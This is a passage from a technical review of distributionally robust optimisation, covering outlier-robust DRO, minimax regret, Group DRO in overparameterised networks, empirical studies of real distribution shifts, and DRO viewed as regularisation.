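A wrongly labelled example has a high loss under any good model, so DRO gives it more weight. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tested how much this harms performance on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 records with ERM, CVaR and chi-squared DRO, none of which used group labels. They then measured accuracy overall and in four overlapping groups: white, other races, male and female.

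Both DRO methods scored below ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. Their losses fell steadily, so the optimiser was working. Zhai and colleagues next trained a model with ERM, deleted the 200 records with the highest losses, and repeated this five times. On the remaining 4,049 records, both DRO methods became accurate and stable. When they then flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, ERM was hardly affected, but both DRO methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

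The flipped labels are stronger evidence than the deletions. The deletions removed a fifth of the data, and since even ERM gets about 31% of COMPAS cases wrong, many of the deleted records probably describe people who were just hard to predict. *Contextures* (2025) acknowledges that the deleted points are not all outliers. It reaches the same conclusion about DRO, but it discusses the same experiments and adds no independent test.

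The remedy is distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), which assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data comes from an arbitrary source of bad records. At each step, the method discards the fraction $\varepsilon$ of a batch with the highest losses and applies CVaR or chi-squared DRO to the rest. If the second moment of the loss is bounded, the resulting model's CVaR on the clean distribution exceeds the best possible value by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Zhai and colleagues prove that no method given only the contaminated data can guarantee a better rate.

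They then tested DORO on COMPAS and two larger data sets: CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs, and CivilComments, where it is to detect toxic comments. These are the accuracies on the worst group:

| | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
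| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

DORO improved on plain DRO in all six comparisons, though the confidence intervals overlap on CivilComments and the gains on COMPAS are under two points. It also steadied training on CelebA, where the standard deviation of CVaR's average accuracy during training fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points, compared with 0.7 for ERM. But plain DRO had already beaten ERM by more than 12 points on CelebA's worst group. The harm outliers do to DRO ranges from minor to serious, depending on the data set.

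DORO has no way to distinguish a faulty record from a rare but genuine one. Applied to the five storms with $\varepsilon = 20\%$, it would discard the 60 mm storm, whether that record was a mistake or the best guide to future storms. Results therefore depend heavily on $\varepsilon$, the fraction discarded. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy peaked at $\varepsilon = 0.5\%$ in one set of runs and fell when $\varepsilon$ was much larger. Zhai and colleagues chose the final models using group labels in the validation data, and found no satisfactory way to choose without them.

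*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises the lack of provable computational guarantees in many earlier methods that combine robustness to outliers with robustness to distribution shift. It proposes two sanity checks for such methods. A combined method should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no distribution shift, and to standard DRO when there are no outliers. The paper's own formulation passes both.

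### When a group is hard for every model

Accurate records can have high losses too. Suppose that, with the variables on file, no available model can get its loss on dam failures below 1.0, whereas the best possible loss on heavy rain is 0.1. A modeller has to choose between two models:

| | Loss on dam failures (best possible 1.0) | Loss on heavy rain (best possible 0.1) | Highest loss | Highest regret |
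|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.05 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 1.10 | 0.15 | 1.10 | 0.10 |

DRO picks model 1, because its highest loss is 0.05 lower. To gain that 0.05 on dam failures, it gives up 0.45 on heavy rain. The last column measures regret, the part of the loss that a better choice of model could have avoided:

$$\text{Regret}_Q(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; x, y)] - \min_{\theta'} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta'; x, y)].$$

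Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed choosing the model whose highest regret over the uncertainty set is smallest. A model's regret on a distribution is its loss minus the lowest loss that any available model achieves on that distribution. In their example, one distribution always produces 0.1 and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must use either 0.3 or 0.6 as an estimate of both means, under squared loss. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses 0.6, because its highest loss is 0.26 and that of 0.3 is 0.29. Both of these losses occur on the second distribution, where almost all of the loss comes from the randomness of the outcomes, which no estimate can reduce. But 0.3 is closer overall to the true means, 0.1 and 0.5, and its highest regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21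 for 0.6.

The learner can find the minimax-regret model with a method like Group DRO's, except that each distribution's weight grows exponentially with its regret instead of its loss. Agarwal and Zhang ran no experiments, but they prove that with $n$ training examples, none counting more than $B$ times its original weight, the highest regret approaches the best achievable value at a rate of $B/\sqrt{n}$. For squared loss and a convex class of models, the gap shrinks at the faster rate of $B/n$ when some model has near-zero regret on every distribution.

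Regret is not always the better criterion, and Agarwal and Zhang give a counterexample themselves. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions. A second has a loss of just over 0.5 on the first distribution and 0.4 on the second, and a third has losses of 0 and 1. Minimax regret selects the first model, although the second does only slightly worse on the first distribution and has a loss 0.5 lower on the second. DRO selects the second model, which is the sensible choice. Minimax regret fails here because it compares each model with the lowest loss any model achieves on each distribution, and no single model achieves the lowest loss on both.

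The standard is also hard to estimate, because the learner has to find the best model for each distribution separately and small groups offer little data for this. If a large network can fit each group perfectly, the best training loss is zero for every group, so regret equals loss. The lowest achievable loss also depends on the inputs. A group that looks irreducibly noisy may only seem so because the data lack a useful variable that could be collected. For example, a record of each dam's age and condition might make dam failures predictable.

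Research since 2025 has made the trade-off more precise. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) compares the two criteria on a newsvendor problem. DRO has the better worst-case profit, as it must, but its advantage there is much smaller than the regret method's advantage on regret. *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster* (2026) applies the distinction to decisions about where to place capacity and how much to build. A design has zero regret under a distribution if no other design would have been cheaper, even if all of them are expensive. The paper also gives an upper bound on the ratio of the worst regret to the worst rise in cost. The bound can be computed before solving either problem, so it gives a planner some idea of whether the choice of criterion matters.

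Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, give the most detailed comparison, for linear models that predict several quantities at once. As the Wasserstein ball shrinks towards zero, ERM, DRO and minimax regret all achieve the best possible rate of regret, up to constant factors. For a fixed radius, DRO still achieves this rate when there are few outputs, or when the unexplained variation is concentrated in a few directions. Otherwise its worst regret can exceed the optimum by a factor that grows with the dimensions and is of order 10 or more for 100 inputs and 100 outputs. ERM's regret has no upper limit, even on well-behaved problems. Minimax regret achieves the optimal rate, and so does a simpler method, ERM with a suitable penalty on large coefficients. In this setting, DRO is therefore a better choice than plain ERM against adversarial shifts,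 but minimax regret or penalised ERM can often do better than both.

### When a large network fits every group

Many modern neural networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more than enough adjustable parameters to fit every training example. If a model's loss is zero on every training example, its average loss and its worst-group loss are both zero, so training on either objective would not change it further. Its errors on new data can still differ greatly between groups. Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern when they trained networks with standard settings on three tasks: Waterbirds, hair colour in CelebA, and MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. With ERM, worst-group accuracy was at least 99.9% on the training data for all three tasks, but 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7% on the test data.

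Group DRO helped once the researchers stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. They either penalised large weights, at up to 10,000 times the usual strength, or ended training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| ERM / Group DRO | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | no benefit |
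| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |
| Best settings for each method | 63.7% / 91.4% | 47.8% / 88.9% | 66.4% / 77.7% |

A constrained network has to lose accuracy somewhere. ERM loses it on the rare groups, whose errors barely affect the average, while Group DRO keeps those groups accurate and loses a little elsewhere. The last row is the fairest comparison, because the constraints that help Group DRO often hurt ERM. Even there, the gains are 11 to 41 points, while average accuracy falls by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The top row has an exception in Waterbirds, where Group DRO gained 17 points although it fitted the training data perfectly.

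Sampling every group equally often can produce much of the gain without an adversary. Models that Sagawa and colleagues trained this way reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, achieving most of the improvement over ERM. On MultiNLI the same method reached only 64.8%, below ERM, so the adaptive weights mattered there.

Small groups overfit more than large ones. In the Waterbirds model with a strong weight penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than in training for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a tunable constant. The amount added is ten times larger for a group of 56 than for a group of 5,600, so training focuses more on reducing the smaller group's loss. This raised worst-group accuracy on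 Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) explained in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* why the weights on training examples stop mattering. Suppose a linear model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and is trained on two examples with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both with label 1. Each training step adds multiples of these inputs to the parameters, so the third parameter stays at zero. The only parameters of this form that fit both examples are (1, 1, 0). Counting the second example a hundred times as much makes the model learn it sooner, but training still ends at (1, 1, 0), so the predictions on every new input are the same.

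The proof covers any method that trains by reweighting examples, even if the weights change during training, as long as they settle at positive values. It applies to linear models with more parameters than examples and, for squared loss, to extremely wide neural networks. In linear classification with logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction ends up the same whatever the example weights. A small penalty on the parameters doesn't help either. If a penalised wide network can still bring its average squared loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This fits the finding that Group DRO needed constraints strong enough to hurt training accuracy.

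The theorem need not apply to real networks, which have finite width and train for a finite time. That may be why Group DRO helped on Waterbirds even with standard settings. The theorem also doesn't cover Wasserstein methods, because they change the inputs and not just the weights on training examples. For methods that reweight, Zhai and colleagues suggest more data or a better starting point from pretraining, larger margins for small groups, or a loss whose slope shrinks more slowly, so that the weights still affect the final model.

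Two results support the more hopeful reading. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applies a new group-reweighting method to the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The method worked best with strong regularisation (constraints such as a weight penalty). Stronger regularisation narrowed the range of group losses on validation data from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares Group DRO with deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer on a small balanced sample. Group DRO generally corrected the models more strongly but took longer to train. On one artificial data set, the original model got nearly every minority example wrong. Group DRO got about half of those examples right but lost some accuracy on the majority.

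## Are the shifts that deployed models meet close to the worst case?

Even a DRO method free of these problems would still optimise for one distribution, the worst in its set. How closely real shifts resemble that distribution is an empirical question, and most of the evidence dates from 2020 or later.

### How to measure closeness to the worst case

With labelled data from both source and target, a researcher could estimate the distance $d$ between them, compute the highest expected loss the model could have at that distance, and see how much of the possible increase actually happened:

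$$\text{share of the worst case} = \frac{L_T - L_S}{L_{\text{worst}}(d) - L_S}.$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the model's expected losses on the source and the target. The five storms had a mean loss of 1.0 and a worst-case loss of 2.50 in a chi-squared ball of size 1. If a target at that distance has a loss of 1.3, the shift has raised the loss by 0.3 out of a possible 1.5, or 20%.

In one target that fits these numbers, 55% of storms bring 10 mm, 5% each bring 20, 30 and 40 mm, and 30% bring 60 mm. This target is exactly as far from the source as the worst case, in which 60% of storms bring 60 mm. But most of the shift is towards light storms, which the model predicts well.

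For the chi-squared distance, the share equals the correlation between the losses and the weights that turn the source into the target, as long as no worst-case weight would fall below zero. This is because the rise in loss is the covariance between the losses and the weights, and the largest possible rise is the product of their standard deviations. The share is therefore near zero for a shift unrelated to the model's mistakes, and negative for a shift towards examples the model gets right.

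A fall in accuracy alone doesn't determine the share, because the worst case depends on the size of the shift. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 20% of the source data and 25% of the target data, a rise of five points. If the shift has size 1, the worst-case error is 60%, a rise of 40 points, and the share is 12.5%. If the shift has size 0.02, the worst-case error is 25.7% and the share is 88%.

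The distance between the source and target distributions is hard to measure. A Y|X-shift cannot be detected without labels from the target. If the target contains a storm heavier than any on record, its KL and chi-squared distances from the source are infinite. The Wasserstein distance stays finite, but its value depends on how the distance between individual records is defined.

Methods exist for computing the worst loss. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) gives one for when some variables may shift while others stay fixed, and *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) considers all subpopulations of a given size. But no published study seems to have compared such a calculation with measured real shifts and reported what share of the worst loss those shifts produce.

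Some computed worst cases look implausible even without measurements of real shifts. In a medical example from *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022), a model predicts illness partly from whether a doctor ordered a test. In the worst case, doctors test sick patients less often and healthy patients more often. Hospitals differ in how freely doctors order tests, but they are unlikely to differ in this way.

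### Shifts between laboratories

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from projects in which many laboratories repeat the same experiments. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites from two such projects in the social sciences. For each pair of sites, they used the result at one (the source) to predict the result at the other (the target), then checked how often a 95% prediction interval contained the observed result.

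Intervals that assumed no shift missed the result too often. Intervals that corrected for recorded differences between the participants, such as age, gender and education, also missed it too often, and sometimes did even worse because they understated the uncertainty that remained after the correction. Intervals based on a worst-case Y|X-shift contained the result often enough once the researchers had set the strength of the shift from the data. Jin and colleagues call this calibration unrealistic because a real user would not have the target results. Even with this calibration, the intervals were too wide, as one would expect if real shifts rarely point in the worst direction.

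Jin and colleagues measured both shifts in standard deviations. The X-shift was the difference in participants' average characteristics between two sites, and the Y|X-shift was the part of the difference in results that those characteristics didn't explain. The Y|X-shift was usually smaller. Intervals calculated on the assumption that it would be smaller were much shorter than the worst-case intervals and still contained the result often enough.

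Their explanation is that these shifts are random. If we cut the population into $M$ small pieces of equal probability and multiply each piece's probability by an independent random factor, some changes raise the result, others lower it, and most of the effect cancels out. Such a shift would raise or lower a model's average loss by roughly $1/\sqrt{M}$ of the worst-case increase, which is 10% for 100 pieces and 1% for 10,000.

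However, the laboratories were trying to follow the same protocol, and one project had invited sites where its leaders expected the original finding to hold. Jin and colleagues do not expect the random model to apply everywhere, and it may fail if, for example, one study recruits university students and the next recruits only middle-aged people. Such changes are common in deployment, such as when a hospital adopts a model trained on another hospital's patients.

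### Shifts between places and groups

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained predictive models using 22 methods, in more than 86,000 configurations, on five tabular data sets from the US census and traffic records. Their benchmark, WhyShift, pairs a source with targets such as other states, cities or years.

To split each loss of accuracy into two parts, they used the method of Cai and colleagues, with $C$ as a distribution of inputs that are common in both source and target. If $\ell_S(x)$ and $\ell_T(x)$ are the average losses at input $x$ with the source's and the target's labels, the loss changes in three steps:

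$$\mathbb{E}_{P_S}[\ell_S(x)] \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_{C}[\ell_S(x)] \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_{C}[\ell_T(x)] \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_{P_T}[\ell_T(x)].$$

The outer steps change only the inputs, so they measure the X-shift. The middle step keeps the inputs the same and changes the labels, so it measures the Y|X-shift. The table gives the results for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The last column shows how well source accuracy predicts target accuracy across all the trained models, with 1 for a perfect linear relation.

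| Task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Part due to Y\|X-shift | Fit between source and target accuracy ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
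| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues report that Y|X-shifts were the main cause in 80% of 169 pairs with an accuracy loss of more than 8 points. The exact proportion is uncertain, because the paper also gives the figure as 87.2% and uses 169 for the total number of pairs across its settings, but Y|X-shifts predominate on either figure. Jin and colleagues found Y|X-shifts to be the weaker kind, but they measured the strength of each shift, whereas Liu and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy. A small change in how labels depend on inputs can reduce accuracy more than a large change in the inputs, if the model predicts well for all of those inputs.

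The relation between inputs and income differed most between California and Puerto Rico for college-educated people in fields such as management and education, where language skills matter. English is the main language in California and Spanish in Puerto Rico, but the data set had no column for English proficiency. When Liu and colleagues added one, the loss of accuracy fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points. Adding the same column brought no significant improvement for a model moved from California to South Dakota.

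A large enough f-divergence ball around the Californian data may contain a distribution like Puerto Rico's. But it also contains a huge number of other distributions, and nothing about the losses in California would lead the adversary to pick the one that resembles Puerto Rico's.

A second tabular benchmark, presented in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023), covers more fields. It tested 19 methods on 15 tasks, from predicting hospital readmissions to predicting who votes. The best ordinary tree-based model lost between 1.3 and 34.5 points of accuracy on the new groups, with a median of 5.1. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a statistically significant gap, so the typical shift outside the benchmark may well be milder. They didn't estimate how large each shift was, so we can't tell how close any of them came to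 the worst case.

No method in TableShift consistently beat the ordinary ones. Robust methods, including DRO, could narrow the gap between source and target accuracy, but they lowered source accuracy. Across all tasks and methods, source accuracy and the change in label frequencies together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy, a far stronger relationship than in WhyShift. Part of the reason may be that TableShift pools tasks of very different difficulty, and a task that is easy on the source tends to be easy on the target too.

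### Wrong distribution or poor tuning?

WhyShift included CVaR, chi-squared DRO, outlier-robust versions of both, and Group DRO. They were competitive in three of the seven settings (Mississippi to Hawaii, New York to Bogotá, and younger to older people) and fell behind in the others. Their accuracy also varied widely with their hyperparameters. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because DRO perturbs the training data without information about the target.

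There are other explanations. The DRO methods trained small neural networks, whereas the strongest competitors were tree ensembles, which tend to do better on tabular data with or without a shift. Liu and colleagues also chose each method's settings on held-out source data, which contain no shift and so tend to favour settings that give little protection against one. When they used data from Puerto Rico instead, DRO improved notably, but so did the tree ensembles.

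Wang, Liu, Cui and Namkoong's expanded version of August 2025 covers 8 data sets, 172 source–target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Y|X-shifts are again the most common kind, and DRO does no better than ordinary methods. The choice of model class and the tuning matter more than the uncertainty set or its radius. Namkoong's slides for a 2024 talk, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, describe a similar analysis of about 10,000 DRO models. The effect of the uncertainty set varied across prediction tasks, and DRO was unreliable even when judged by accuracy in the worst state.

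These findings leave open whether DRO optimised for the wrong target or just used a poor model. To compare the worst-case distribution with real states, Namkoong also tested logistic regression models, a simple kind of classifier, on the worst case of a DRO model trained on California. Even the logistic regression model trained on California had low accuracy. He concludes that the worst-case distribution does not match the real targets.

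In another test, he removed neural networks from the comparison by training tree ensembles directly on the worst-case distribution of KL DRO. On the health insurance task, accuracy improved in the worst of the 50 target states but fell a lot across the targets overall. The worst-case distribution was therefore a poor guide to most states, though it was useful for the hardest one. An agency that has to serve every state and is held accountable for the worst result might accept the lower overall accuracy.

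The test only approximates DRO, because the distribution was the worst case for a different model and the trees were trained on it once, whereas in DRO the adversary and learner respond to each other repeatedly. Still, if the worst case had resembled the typical target, training on it should have helped the trees.

A badly chosen radius could also explain some of the poor results. In simulations by Li and colleagues, when the modeller had assumed far too small a shift, DRO could do worse than robust satisficing, a method that limits how fast the loss can rise with distance from the source. The simulations also confirmed that a radius that is much too large harms performance.

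### Artificial and natural changes to images

Researchers often test the robustness of image models by altering the images themselves, for example with noise, blur or adversarial changes. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether robustness to these changes carries over to unmodified photographs from new sources. They evaluated 204 models for ImageNet, a standard image data set, under 213 test conditions.

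Better models tend to do better on every test, so the researchers had to separate robustness from general accuracy. They fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted test from its accuracy on the standard one, using models without any special robustness training. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above that curve:

$$\rho = \text{accuracy on shifted test} - \beta(\text{accuracy on standard test}).$$

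If ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the standard test get 70% on the shifted test, a model that scores 80% and 73% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

Taori and colleagues then compared robustness to artificial changes with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar corruptions. For adversarial alterations it was −0.05, so a model's resistance to them gave almost no indication of how well it would perform on the new photographs. Only training on much larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and it did not always help. In the best case it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

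Two of the natural tests were an exception. They used video, and counted a model as correct only if it was right on the worst of about 20 neighbouring frames. Models with adversarial training had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of these tests and 4.9 on the other. So preparing for small worst-case changes did carry over to tests that scored models on the worst of several similar images. But adversarial training also reduced the models' general accuracy, and on average they were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on these tests than comparable models without it.

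On another data set, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. The weak average correlations therefore do not rule out large gains on particular shifts.

ImageNet-A comes closer to a worst-case distribution. Its creators downloaded photographs and kept only those that one model, a ResNet-50, got wrong. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 did hardly better than chance on it, but among more accurate models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The ordinary natural shifts caused smaller initial losses of accuracy, but progress on them was much slower.

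Taori and colleagues tested no DRO models, because they knew of none already trained on ImageNet. Adversarial training is closely related to Wasserstein DRO, so their results are more relevant to Wasserstein sets than to sets that reweight the training data. For Group DRO, the evidence comes from benchmarks with several named training domains. Taori and colleagues cite Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who found that ERM did at least as well as eight specialised methods, including Group DRO, on their benchmark DomainBed. On WILDS, a collection of real shifts such as those between hospitals, Group DRO was one of the baselines and generally failed to close the gap between source and target accuracy.

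### Larger comparisons and shifts over time

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, extended the census comparison to every ordered pair of 51 US states and territories on three tasks, 7,650 pairs in all, and included five DRO methods. Their own method writes each census record as sentences, converts the sentences into a list of numbers with a language model, and trains a small neural network on those numbers.

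They counted how often each method came first, leaving out pairs where the winner led by one point or less. Their network won 85% of the remaining pairs on income, 78% on moving house and 45% on health insurance, so all the other methods together, including DRO, won at most 15%, 22% and 55%. Further training on 32 labelled examples from the target raised the network's figures to 86%, 86% and 56%. On health insurance, those examples added 1.2 points on average, but 5.4 points in the 500 worst pairs. A few target labels therefore helped most where the shift did the most damage, which is the situation DRO is meant for. Even the version without further training had used 32 labelled target examples to choose its settings, so neither result applies to a target about which nothing is known.

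Another approach uses foundation models for tabular data, which are large pretrained models that take a whole training set as input and then make predictions. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, from 2024, notes that no tabular method had consistently outperformed ordinary supervised learning, which ignores shifts. Its model learns from synthetic data sets in which shifts appear in proportion to their assumed probability. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* says that research on how such models perform under shifts is limited.

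Moving to another state may also be unusual for a deployed model. A bank's model, for example, usually keeps much the same customers from year to year. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) takes up the argument that all tabular data have a time dimension, so benchmarks should train on earlier data and test on later data. In the WhyShift table, the one shift over time had the smallest loss of accuracy and was the only natural shift caused mainly by changes in the inputs. A single case is weak evidence, but it suggests that shifts between places may exaggerate how often the relation between inputs and labels changes in ordinary use.

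Benchmarks can also err in the other direction, because they contain only shifts for which someone has labelled data from both the training and target distributions. *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts* addresses the common case in which no target data are available for evaluation. One of its solutions is to search the existing data for a split into training and test sets whose summary statistics differ as much as possible. This produces a demanding test, but the split may not resemble the next real shift. It also can't include an event with no precedent in the data, such as the flood after Hurricane Ida.

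## Is preparing for the worst case useful even if it never occurs?

If real shifts rarely resemble the worst case, a defence of DRO cannot depend on the worst case occurring. The oldest such defence is that the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss under every distribution in the uncertainty set.

### What the upper bound can decide

Suppose a flood agency will only use a model that errs on at most 35% of cases, whatever the future mix of heavy rain, storm surge and dam failure. Of the three invented flood models, only model B qualifies, with a worst-group error of 30%. It remains the only one that qualifies even if no dam ever fails again. If the agency lowers its limit to 25%, no model qualifies, although all three err on less than 25% of heavy-rain and storm-surge cases.

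The bound is much less useful for comparing two models on the distribution that actually occurs, as in the heavy rain example with models A and B. It also cannot establish that the DRO model beats the ERM model on every distribution in the set, because the set includes the training distribution, where ERM has the lowest average loss.

Bounds also loosen quickly as the set grows. A classifier with an ordinary error rate of 5% has a worst-case error of 27% in a chi-squared ball of size 1 and 54% in a ball of size 5. A coin toss between two labels has an expected error of 50% on every distribution. In the larger ball, that is a better guarantee than the classifier's, even though the classifier may still err on only 5% of the data it is used on.

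The modeller also has to estimate the bound from data, and Duchi and Namkoong proved in 2018 that broad sets make this harder. For chi-squared balls, the gap between the learned model's worst-case loss and the best possible one shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ examples, so halving it takes about four times as much data. For one of the related balls that let the adversary put more weight on a few examples, the rate is $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the gap takes about sixteen times as much data.

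### The worst case as a penalty on variance

The set of distributions that DRO considers can miss the true one even when nothing shifts after training. If rainfall can take any value, no reweighting of the training records matches the distribution that produced them, so an f-divergence ball around those records doesn't contain it. DRO can still help, because preparing for the worst case also acts as regularisation, a penalty added to the training loss to prevent overfitting.

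Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, studied chi-squared balls whose radius $\rho/n$ shrinks as data accumulate. If $\bar\ell$ is the mean training loss and $s$ the standard deviation of the losses, then

$$\text{worst-case loss} = \bar\ell + \sqrt{2\rho}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

as long as no worst-case weight becomes negative. This is the chi-squared formula from before, with the size set to $2\rho/n$. The fraction $s/\sqrt n$ is the standard error, the typical chance error in an average of $n$ losses, so the worst case works like an upper confidence limit. With 10,000 storms and $\rho = 3$, a model with mean loss 1.00 and standard deviation 1.5 scores 1.037. A model with mean loss 1.01 and standard deviation 0.5 scores 1.022, and DRO prefers it. The worst-case distribution here is a device for measuring how far to trust an average.

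Kuhn and colleagues note that the formula is at least an upper bound for chi-squared balls of any radius, and that small balls of most other f-divergences penalise the variance in the same way. A modeller could add the variance penalty directly, but that usually makes the training problem non-convex, so an optimiser may get stuck at a poor solution. The worst-case loss stays convex whenever the original loss is convex. With a strong variance penalty, training can also lower the penalised loss by making the model's best predictions worse. This can't happen with the worst-case loss, because it never falls when the loss on an example rises.

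Duchi and Namkoong constructed an example in which preparing for the worst case helps even though the distribution doesn't shift. Each data point is 0 with probability $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the sample size, and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability. The task is to estimate the median, which is 0. If the sample contains too many 1s, ERM estimates 1. For samples of 20 or more, ERM makes a mistake of this kind at least 8.8% of the time, and its expected loss is then at least $1/\sqrt n$ above the minimum. The robust method's excess loss shrinks much faster, like $\log n / n$, with high probability. Losses are measured relative to the loss of the estimate 0, so the loss of that estimate has no variance and the variance penalty favours it.

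Duchi and Namkoong also tested the method on real data, with training and test examples from the same source. One task was to predict whether an HIV enzyme cuts a given protein fragment, which happened in 1,360 of 6,590 cases. With $\rho = 10{,}000$, the error on this rarer class fell from 18.8% to 14.7%, while the error on the common class rose from 3.2% to 3.3%. Overall error fell from 6.4% to 5.7%, but the average logistic loss rose from 0.17 to 0.30. They say they can't explain why the two measures moved in opposite directions.

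In the second test, the model had to recognise four topics in news articles, of which economics was the rarest. ERM found 67.6% of the economics articles, and 89.0% of its economics labels were correct. With $\rho = 100{,}000$, these figures were 76.8% and 86.6%. Increasing $\rho$ tenfold raised the share found to 79.7% but cut the share of correct labels to 74.8%.

These balls were large enough that the adversary could have put all the weight on 23% of the training records in the HIV test. In the news test, the figure was 29% at the setting that worked well and 4% at the one that did harm. The gains therefore come from giving much more weight to hard examples, and small-ball theory only partly explains them. Still, they show that DRO can improve accuracy when future data look just like past data.

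The method also has a drawback. Duchi and Namkoong prove that the penalty generally biases the estimate, most strongly when the variance of the loss changes quickly as the model changes. For linear regression with the right variables and normally distributed errors, ERM is close to the best possible method, and the penalty's bias disappears in large samples.

### The worst case as a penalty on coefficients

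A Wasserstein ball leads to a different penalty. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, proved that for logistic regression with coefficients $\beta$, and labels $y$ of 1 or −1 that the adversary cannot change,

$$\min_{\beta}\max_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\log(1+e^{-y\beta^{\top}x})\big] = \min_\beta\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log(1+e^{-y_i\beta^{\top}x_i}) + \delta\,\|\beta\|,$$

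where $\delta$ is the radius of the ball. The robust problem is ordinary logistic regression plus a penalty, equal to the radius times the size of the coefficients. To see why, move a record by some distance. The score $\beta^{\top}x$ changes by at most $\|\beta\|$ times that distance, and the loss never changes faster than the score. An average movement of $\delta$ can therefore raise the average loss by at most $\delta\|\beta\|$.

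The adversary gets close to this limit by moving a tiny share of the records very far. With a single coefficient of 0.08 per millimetre of rain and a radius of 5 mm, the penalty is 0.4. The adversary can nearly reach that by adding 50,000 mm of rain to one storm in 10,000 while still recording no flood. Such a storm will never happen, but the resulting penalty is a standard statistical tool.

The penalty depends on how the modeller measures distance. If distance is the largest change in any single input, the penalty is the sum of the absolute coefficients, as in the lasso, a method that sets many coefficients to zero. If distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the penalty is the straight-line length of the coefficient vector. Blanchet and colleagues proved similar results for linear regression with squared loss and for support vector machines, another kind of classifier.

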